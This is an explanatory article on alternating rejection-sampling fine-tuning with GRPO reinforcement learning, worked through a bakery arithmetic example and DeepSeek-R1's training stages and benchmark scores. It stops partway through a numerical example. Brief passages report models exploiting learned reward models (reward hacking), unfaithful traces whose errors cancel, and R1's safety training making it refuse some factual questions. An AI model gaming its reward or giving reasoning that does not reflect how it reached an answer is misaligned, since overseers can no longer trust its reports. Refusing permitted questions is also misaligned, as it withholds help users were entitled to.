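# Alternating rejection-sampling fine-tuning with outcome reinforcement learning

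## Supervised rounds, reinforcement stages and why they are alternated

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train some of these models by alternating between reward and imitation. They reward a model for correct final answers, collect its solutions, discard those that fail a test, and train a model to imitate the rest. Then they return to rewarding correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the recipe widely known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the model of that name.

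If rewarding correct answers already improves the model, it is not obvious why one should pause reinforcement learning to train the model on its own output. One explanation is that imitating well-chosen outputs moves the model's reasoning back toward forms that people can read and endorse. Another is that imitation mainly passes on whatever the model has already learned from the reward, including bad habits. Distinguishing these explanations requires some terms, most of which can be introduced with one arithmetic problem.

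### One problem, four solutions

A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 47 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 25.

A language model can answer this question differently each time, because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over all the replies it might write to a prompt, is called a *policy*. The working before the final answer is a *trace*. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose four draws from one checkpoint give the replies below. The Chinese words mean "trays", "sold" and "left", and the last column comes from a formula explained below.

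| Trace | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 × 12 = 72; 72 − 47 = 25 | 25 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Mixed-language | 6 盘 × 12, so 72, 卖 47, 剩 25 | 25 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Cancelling errors | 6 × 12 = 62; 62 − 47 = 25 | 25 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 6 × 12 = 72; 72 − 47 = 35 | 35 | 0 | −1.73 |

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example responses, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of each token in those responses. In its plain form, every example counts equally. If the cancelling-errors trace is among the examples, training raises the probability of "6 × 12 = 62" along with the rest of the trace.

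In *rejection sampling*, the developer gets the examples by drawing several responses per prompt and keeping only those that pass a test. If the test is "the final answer is 25", three of the four traces pass. A stricter test could also recompute each equation, which would remove the trace whose errors cancel but keep the mixed-language trace.

*Outcome reinforcement learning* scores each of the same four traces only by its final answer, not by its steps. It makes the high-scoring traces more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable, then samples new traces from the updated model and repeats the process, often for thousands of updates.

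### Group-relative policy optimization

Most alternating pipelines do their reinforcement learning with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The problem it addresses is that a raw score means little without a baseline. A reward of 1 is no news on a question the model always gets right, and is big news on a question it nearly always gets wrong. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict the reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network. It draws a group of G responses to the same question and uses the group's own average:

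$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the response's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other responses in the group. In the simplest version, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if a checker finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For the baker's rolls, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If only one of the four had been correct, it would have received +1.73 and the three failures −0.58 each. A rare success is therefore reinforced strongly. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean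 and the model learns nothing from the question.

Group size matters because GRPO calculates a response's advantage entirely by comparing it with the other responses to the same prompt. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs therefore often draw far more samples per prompt than other methods do. DeepSeek drew 64 per prompt for its mathematics model and 16 for R1.

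GRPO discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. It compares the probability of the sampled text under the new policy with its probability under the policy that produced it, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that one batch gives little incentive for a large change. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. In the iterative version of the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath*, each iteration begins by resetting the reference to the current policy, so the penalty slows drift but does not guarantee that the reasoning will stay close to ordinary prose.

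Under outcome reward, GRPO assigns a trace's advantage to every token in it, so in the table it reinforces the incorrect step "6 × 12 = 62" as strongly as the correct step "6 × 12 = 72".

### The loop

A *reinforcement stage* is one continuous period of outcome reinforcement learning. A *supervised round* is one cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. Put together:

1. **Reinforce.** Run outcome reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and save a checkpoint.
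2. **Sample.** Draw several traces per prompt from that checkpoint.
3. **Filter.** Keep the traces with correct answers, and apply any further tests, for instance on language or length.
4. **Fine-tune.** Train a model on the traces that remain, often mixed with other data.
5. **Reinforce again,** starting from the fine-tuned model. Then stop, or go back to step 2.

Many pipelines add a *cold start* before step 1. They fine-tune the model on a small set of example traces so that reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes in a sensible format.

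Step 4 refers to "a model" because the developer can either continue training the reinforced checkpoint or train an earlier model on the reinforced checkpoint's traces. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out. This is distillation in the plain sense, since one model learns from another's outputs, though the round may also achieve other things.

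### From game playing to language models

Steps 2 to 4 are older than reasoning models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and applied it to the board game Hex. A tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, serves as a slow expert, and a neural network learns to imitate the moves that the search selects. The improved network then guides the next search, which makes that search stronger. The network improves each round because the search selects better moves than the network would choose without it.

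Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the idea to written reasoning, with an answer key instead of tree search as the expert. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with about ten worked examples and had it write a rationale for each question in a training set. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process using the new model to write the rationales. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8%.

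A loop like this stalls on questions the model never solves, because they contribute no training examples. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues added "rationalization", in which they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write a justification, and then deleted the hint from the training example. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, but made little difference on grade-school word problems, where the model reached only 10.7%.

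In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reduced it to a single round with many samples. They drew 100 solutions per question, used Python to discard any with a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They showed that the variety of correct solutions matters more than their number. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53 correct solutions per question, but only about 5 were distinct. Training on the distinct solutions raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter version produced 89 correct solutions per question, but fewer than 3 were distinct, and its accuracy did not improve. Pooling solutions from several models raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%.

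In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, from the same month, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) split the cycle into a "Grow" step, which samples a large batch, and several "Improve" steps, which fine-tune on that batch with a rising quality threshold. Their task was machine translation, so they used a learned scoring model instead of an answer key. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) returned to right-or-wrong rewards, applying the method to competition mathematics and programming with Google's PaLM 2 models. They restarted from the base model at every round, which did about as well on the training task as continuing from the last model and much better on other tasks. They found that the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

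All of these methods consist of supervised rounds, and all but the single-round version from Yuan and colleagues repeat them. None has a separate policy-gradient stage, which would adjust the model's weights directly in the direction that raises expected reward, as GRPO does. But filtering and imitating is itself a rough policy-gradient step. Zelikman and colleagues showed that with a 0-or-1 reward, the gradient of expected reward drops every trace that ends in a wrong answer and raises the probability of the others. On the baker's question, filtering gives the four traces weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0, while GRPO gives +0.58 three times and −1.73 once.

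### What each half supplies

If a supervised round is already a crude form of reinforcement learning, the case for adding a real reinforcement stage rests on two differences, fresh samples and penalties for failure. *DeepSeekMath* tested both on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Early in training, fine-tuning on filtered samples from the constantly updated model performed about as well as fine-tuning on samples from the starting model. It later performed clearly better, because the starting model's solutions become less useful as the trained model improves. GRPO outperformed fine-tuning on fresh samples, which DeepSeek attributed to its ability to reinforce or penalize different responses by different amounts. However, GRPO also used graded scores from a learned reward model, while the fine-tuning method used only correctness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that ability.

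Online reinforcement learning does not always outperform supervised rounds. On one translation benchmark, Gulcehre and colleagues gave PPO a similar amount of training data to one Grow step and got an average score of 71.6, against 77.8 for one Grow step and four Improve steps. Translation with a learned scorer is very different from mathematics with an answer key, and PPO is easier to tune badly than supervised training, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the supervised stage is the weaker one.

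The case for interrupting reinforcement with a supervised round is more practical. Rewarding correct answers does not constrain how the reasoning is written, and the traces from R1-Zero, DeepSeek's purely reinforced model, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A supervised round lets developers intervene, because the traces are saved to a file before any model trains on them. Gulcehre and colleagues list this among the advantages of their method because people can inspect the data and catch a model that is gaming its reward. Developers can also add material that no answer key covers. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) describes R1's supervised round mainly as the stage that restored general abilities such as chat.

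None of this amounts to a theory of when to switch between supervised and reinforcement training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what each does inside a model, and its open questions include whether to interleave the two at all and how to schedule them.

### Readable, faithful, endorsed

"Better reasoning" can mean at least three things here, and a round can improve one while leaving the others alone.

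*Readability* is how easily a person can follow a trace. The mixed-language trace is hard to follow for anyone who knows only English, although its arithmetic is correct.

*Faithfulness* is how far a trace reports what actually determined the answer. The cancelling-errors trace is readable but may not be faithful. A model that had actually computed 62 − 47 would have written 15, so the 25 may well have come from somewhere other than the written steps. Rationalization in STaR raises the same problem, because the model wrote its justification with the answer in view and the training example doesn't show this. Those justifications still raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so a rising score is no evidence of faithfulness. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from theorem proving. Its model wrote a thought in plain language before each formal proof step. One thought contained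 a calculation error, but the proof was still valid because the proof checker did that calculation itself.

*Endorsement* is whether a person who reads the trace judges it a good reason for the answer. Zelikman and colleagues measured something close to this by asking 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for 50 questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained one's, and 74% more likely to prefer it to one written by a person. The researchers attributed the 74% figure to the poor quality of the crowdsourced human explanations. The 30% figure is modest evidence that filtering on answers alone can produce reasoning that people like better. However, the model had not been through a reinforcement stage, so there was no reward-driven drift for the supervised round to undo.

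### Two readings of a supervised round

Under the *re-anchoring* reading, a supervised round moves a model's reasoning back toward forms that people can read and endorse. If this is right, readers should prefer traces from after the round to traces from before it, on questions the round did not include. The difference should also depend on what provides the anchor. A filter that checks only the final answer treats clean and mixed-language traces alike, so a round with no other filter needs another anchor, such as human-edited examples in the training mix or a base model whose habits are closer to ordinary prose. STaR offers a little support. Its later rationales tended to drift from the style of the original worked examples, and keeping those examples in the prompt during sampling sharply reduced the drift, even though the answer filter was the same.

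On the *distillation* reading, the supervised round mainly transfers what reinforcement has already found. If so, accuracy should survive the transfer, the reinforced model's strategies should appear even in a base model that never underwent reinforcement, and any habit the filter does not test for should carry over too. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The model had become more consistent at producing answers already within its reach, so a copy of it would inherit that consistency rather than any new ability.

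*DeepSeek-R1* describes the cold-start traces as showing a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", but elsewhere it describes the trajectories that R1-Zero discovered as "subsequently distilled" to train other models.

Both readings can be true because they can apply to different features of the same traces. Suppose a developer filters the baker's four solutions for a correct answer and a single language. This removes the wrong trace and the mixed-language one, leaving two. A model fine-tuned on those two will write in one language and be easier to follow, which is re-anchoring. But the trace with cancelling errors now makes up half of the training examples, up from a third of the correct solutions.

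## One complete run: how DeepSeek-R1 was trained

DeepSeek first described this run in *DeepSeek-R1*, a preprint from January 2025. In September 2025, *Nature* published a fuller account by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a supplement on the data, the costs and several side experiments. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer reviewers' comments led the team to describe the model in less human terms and to clarify details such as the kinds of training data.

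The *Nature* version adds test scores for three intermediate checkpoints, named Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Its discussion of the scores shows which step produced each one.

| Step | Starting weights | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reinforcement | V3-Base | Reward for correct answers and format | R1-Zero |
| Cold start | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of restyled R1-Zero traces | Dev1 |
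| First reinforcement stage | Dev1 | Reward for correct answers and consistent language | Dev2 |
| Supervised round | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces from Dev2 | Dev3 |
| Second reinforcement stage | Dev3 | The same rewards, plus learned rewards for helpfulness and safety | R1 |

DeepSeek's run had three branches, each starting from the same base model. The first produced R1-Zero, the second produced Dev1 and then Dev2, and the third produced Dev3 and then R1. Only text passed from one branch to the next. For example, Dev3 did not inherit Dev2's weights and learned from Dev2 only by imitating its traces.

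### R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, but had not yet taught it to follow instructions. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a prompt template to tell the model to put its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and, with equal weight, for using the tags.

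Programs checked that mathematical answers matched the reference answers and that code passed test cases. The question pool described in the supplement includes 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that a policy can learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

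R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, its pass@1 (average accuracy) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, and both accuracy and actual response length jumped.

The style of the traces changed too. DeepSeek found that words suggesting second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. The set-up did little to prevent these changes, because the penalty for moving away from a reference model was small and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

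V3-Base's pre-training data contained a good deal of mathematical reasoning. It also included some web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek writes that it did not include these deliberately. When training restarts from V3-Base, the model therefore starts with habits that come partly from other AI systems.

The two accounts give different scores for R1-Zero. In the preprint, it scores 71.0% on AIME 2024 and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guo and colleagues report 77.9% and 75.8%. Its scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are the same in both. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME in both accounts, so its lead over R1-Zero shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.9, which weakens the case that the longer pipeline improved mathematical reasoning.

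### The cold start

DeepSeek made the cold-start data mainly from R1-Zero's output. It collected thousands of varied prompts and sampled several traces for each at a temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) It kept the traces that had a correct final answer and a readable format. To filter them, it used a program to compare mathematical expressions, and it applied rules to reject traces with repetition or mixed languages.

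Human annotators then rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek prompted a language model with these examples to rewrite more traces in the same style, and people checked all of its rewrites. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base, refined the text and translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. It also wrote a clear solution to follow each trace, because R1-Zero gave only the final answer after its reasoning. For trivial sums such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the whole response, so that the training data would include some short responses.

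Programming problems needed an extra step because the contest sites do not publish their test cases. DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that exposed errors in submissions known to be wrong.

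DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that begin by working out what the problem asks, reason in detail, and include reflection and checking. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 uses "I" more often.

The two accounts give different reasons for this step. The preprint cites two technical benefits, a more stable start to reinforcement learning and better performance, as well as readability. In the supplement, DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven" because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it resembles first-person thought. DeepSeek also warns that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the style mainly to its own engineering rather than to any human-like intelligence in the model.

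Rewriting a trace for the cold start makes it easier to read, but the rewritten text is no longer the text that led R1-Zero to its answer. If the original skipped a step or reached the answer by a lucky guess, a fluent rewrite could make the weakness harder to see. DeepSeek instructed DeepSeek-V3 to keep the final solution faithful to the trace and add no new reasoning, but that doesn't ensure that the trace reflects how the model got its answer. DeepSeek also conceded that making R1-Zero's raw reasoning follow human conventions might limit its potential.

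### The first reinforcement stage

DeepSeek then trained Dev1 using much the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, with a maximum response length of 32,768 tokens. It set the clipping parameter in GRPO to 10, so the probability ratio for a successful response can reach 11 before clipping takes effect, whereas common settings allow only a few tenths above 1. DeepSeek found that a lower value cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability. Neither the clipping nor the regularly updated reference model did much to keep the traces close to the cold-start style.

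Language mixing reappeared during training, so DeepSeek added a reward for it:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

It added this number directly to the other rewards. The baker's problem from the previous section shows how much difference that can make. The mixed-language trace contains four words, only one of them English, so its language reward is 0.25. The other traces consist of equations, which the table counts as fully consistent. The table leaves out the format reward, which would be the same for all four traces.

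| Trace | Correctness | Language | Total | Advantage without language reward | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | +0.98 |
| Mixed-language | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.58 | −0.70 |
| Cancelling errors | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | +0.98 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 | −1.26 |

Training now discourages the mixed-language trace even though its answer is right. It also reinforces the trace with cancelling errors more strongly than before, because the new reward depends only on which language the words are in. On questions that the model always answers correctly, the correctness rewards are all equal, so differences in language alone determine the advantages.

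DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning without the reward, but remained stable with it. The reward left accuracy on AIME about the same and slightly lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable output.

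In this experiment from the supplement, the 7-billion-parameter model had already learned from traces that DeepSeek had filtered to remove mixed languages, but it began mixing languages again once reinforcement learning resumed. If other aspects of readability behave the same way, a supervised round can restore them only temporarily, unless the next reinforcement stage also rewards them. The experiment covers one small model and one feature that a program can count, so it is only suggestive about other aspects of readability.

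### The supervised round

After the first reinforcement stage converged, DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate training data, sampling several responses per prompt and keeping only the correct ones. The first stage had used only questions whose answers rules could check. DeepSeek now added other questions and used DeepSeek-V3 to grade some of the answers against a reference.

DeepSeek filtered the samples for readability as well as correctness. It found Dev2's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", despite the cold start and the language reward, so it removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained.

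These filters mostly check how a trace is presented, and none of the three readability rules would catch a false step written in clear English. DeepSeek's example judging prompt includes an instruction to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so DeepSeek-V3, the judge, may have caught some faulty steps. But DeepSeek used this judge for only part of the data, and when the reference is only a final answer, the judge has little to compare the reasoning with.

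DeepSeek added about 200,000 non-reasoning samples, covering writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. It reused many of these from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. The *Nature* version also mentions software-engineering data, such as program repair and web development. For some of these tasks, though not for simple messages such as "hello", DeepSeek-V3 wrote a trace before the answer. It followed style instructions to write short paragraphs in a conversational tone, avoid technical formatting, and pay close attention to what the user needs. Human annotators checked the accuracy of the outputs.

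The supplement gives the number and average length of the samples in each domain. The last column below follows from multiplying the two.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

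General samples make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the text. Fine-tuning trains on each token, so long mathematical and programming responses make up most of what the model learns to imitate. Most of that text came from a model that had already been through a reinforcement learning stage.

One of the mathematical samples shows that the supervised round passed on both the friendly voice of the cold start and the habit of checking earlier work. The trace opens in that voice ("Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem"). Later, a formula is followed by "Wait, that seems too simplified" and a review of five earlier steps. R1-Zero had developed that kind of checking under reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek had deliberately kept it in the cold-start traces. So at least some of the readable style that Dev3 learned in this round came from copying Dev2, which had learned it from the cold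 start.

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection instead of continuing from Dev2. It trained for two epochs (passes through the data) according to the preprint, and two to three according to the supplement. It also trained smaller models on the collection. One with 32 billion parameters outperformed a model of the same size trained only by reinforcement learning.

Making the supervised data took 5,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 processors, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1's own training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000, including $10,000 for the data. These figures cover only processor time and exclude the pre-training of V3-Base. The low cost of the data depended on the expensive training of R1-Zero, because the cold-start traces came from that model.

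### The second reinforcement stage

The final stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher temperatures now led to incoherent text. It kept the language reward and the rule-based rewards for reasoning. For general questions, it used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. It scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the whole response, including the trace. In this stage, therefore, the trace could affect the reward through its safety as well as its language.

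DeepSeek used the general questions and the learned rewards only for the final 400 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers want. In an example from the supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising during a run while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

### Results at each stage

Guo and colleagues tested R1-Zero, the three intermediate checkpoints and R1 on the same benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and all are percentages except DROP's overlap score and the Codeforces ratings.

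| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese olympiad mathematics | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
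| Codeforces rating (percentile) | Contest programming | 1,444 (80.4) | 1,534 (84.5) | 1,687 (90.5) | 1,746 (92.1) | 2,029 (96.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | Corrected version of MMLU | 85.6 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
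| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| FRAMES | Questions on long documents | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
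| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| CLUEWSC | Chinese language understanding | 93.1 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| C-SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in Chinese | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The supplement breaks LiveCodeBench down by difficulty:

| Checkpoint | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
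|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 98.07 | 58.78 | 17.09 |
| Dev1 | 99.52 | 73.31 | 23.21 |
| Dev2 | 100.00 | 81.76 | 30.36 |
| Dev3 | 100.00 | 81.42 | 33.16 |
| R1 | 100.00 | 83.45 | 34.44 |

DeepSeek says Dev1 lost some of R1-Zero's reasoning ability because the cold-start dataset was small. But Dev1 wasn't trained from R1-Zero's weights, so comparing it with the base model is just as useful. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. Fine-tuning V3-Base on thousands of traces produced Dev1, which scored 59.0%. Dev1 therefore achieved about 70% of R1-Zero's gain with no reinforcement learning of its own. This is strong evidence that a few thousand well-chosen examples can transfer, or bring out, much of what reinforcement learning had produced.

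The supervised round gives similar evidence on a larger scale. Dev3 had no reinforcement stage, yet it roughly matched or exceeded Dev2 on most reasoning tests. AIME rose from 74.0% to 78.1% and CNMO from 73.9% to 77.3%, while MATH-500 slipped from 95.9% to 95.4%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that rise is little more than one extra problem solved. On LiveCodeBench, the score on hard problems rose by 2.8 points and the score on medium ones fell by 0.34. DeepSeek concludes that each stage brings a significant improvement on complex programming problems, but the medium score did not improve in the supervised round.

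This is what the distillation reading predicts, because accuracy held up in a model with different weights. The largest gains were on other tasks. Aider-Polyglot rose by 19.2 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the added software-engineering and general data, and scores for following instructions and answering open-ended requests rose by less. Some knowledge scores fell, including C-Eval by 5.5 points.

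R1 scores lower than R1-Zero on two difficult tests, with 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond and 78.8% against 88.1% on CNMO. Guo and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant, along with R1's smaller lead on AIME. The gap already existed at Dev1, and the supervised round probably didn't cause it, since both of R1's scores rose slightly from Dev2 to Dev3. The human-styled cold start may have moved the model away from effective ways of reasoning, as DeepSeek suspected it might. But R1-Zero also had far more computing time and, late in training, twice the maximum response length, and either could explain the difference.

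R1's lower score on C-SimpleQA probably has a different cause, its safety training. The preprint reports that this training made R1 refuse some of the questions, and that R1 could score over 70% without it.

### Why the scores cannot decide between the two readings

Three things changed at once between Dev2 and Dev3, so comparing them is not a clean before-and-after test of the supervised round. First, DeepSeek made Dev2 by applying reinforcement learning to Dev1, but started Dev3 from V3-Base. Second, it filtered the traces used to train Dev3, keeping only those that were correct and met the formatting rules. Third, it added general and software-engineering samples, as well as new kinds of reasoning question, to the training data.

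Any of these changes could explain the rise on AIME. The filter may have removed muddled reasoning, the model may have learned something new from the wider range of questions, or restarting from V3-Base may have avoided bad habits that Dev2 had picked up. To separate these causes, DeepSeek could have fine-tuned Dev2 on the same 800,000 samples, which would isolate the effect of the starting weights. It could also have fine-tuned V3-Base on correct traces without the readability filters, or without the general samples. The stage table includes none of these runs. It also has no run that goes straight from the first reinforcement stage to the second, so it cannot show that the supervised round was necessary.

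DeepSeek nevertheless calls both kinds of training "indispensable". It argues in the supplement that reinforcement learning finds ways of reasoning that human examples would not supply, while supervised training covers tasks such as creative writing, where reliable rewards are hard to define. This argument supports using both to broaden the model's abilities, but it gives no reason to think that supervised training makes mathematical reasoning more readable or more faithful.

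More runs would not help much without different measurements. The mathematics and programming scores depend only on answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come closer to measuring human preference, but the judge is another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek showed it only the final summaries, so an unreadable reasoning trace followed by a clear summary would not lower a model's score on either test.

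The final model's language consistency is no better evidence, because DeepSeek rewarded consistency in both reinforcement learning stages and filtered for it in between. Guo and colleagues also report that R1 may still reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

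## What filtering and imitation do to a model's mix of reasoning styles

DeepSeek's scores don't isolate the effect of filtering on how a model reasons, but that effect is easier to work out theoretically. It depends on how strongly the filter favours readable traces and how much more often one style of reasoning leads to the right answer than another.

### The filtered target

Suppose a developer samples traces from a policy π, throws away the wrong ones, and passes the rest through a filter on style. Let r(x, y) be 1 if trace y reaches the right answer to prompt x and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(y) be the chance that y passes the style filter. The surviving traces follow the distribution

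$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, f(y)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the fraction of all samples that survive. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fine-tuning on the survivors pushes the model toward q, the *filtered target*. The formula is ordinary rejection sampling from statistics: if you accept each draw with some set probability, the accepted draws follow the original distribution reweighted by that probability. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which applies the idea to image generators, treats it as folklore.

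Now compare two correct traces, y₁ and y₂:

$$\frac{q(y_1 \mid x)}{q(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} \times \frac{f(y_1)}{f(y_2)}$$

If the developer filters only for correctness, f is constant and the last factor is 1, so the relative probabilities of the two traces do not change. Any preference for readable reasoning has to enter through f. A model that solves the baker's problem in mixed Chinese and English three times as often as in clean English will still do so after a perfect round. This is a very pure case of distillation, because q is then the closest to π of all the distributions that never give a wrong answer, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

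### One round with numbers

Suppose a model's traces divide as follows, using invented numbers. In this example, the unreadable style succeeds more often, as it might after long training that rewards only answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 15% | 25% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Unreadable | 45% | 15% | 60% | 75% |

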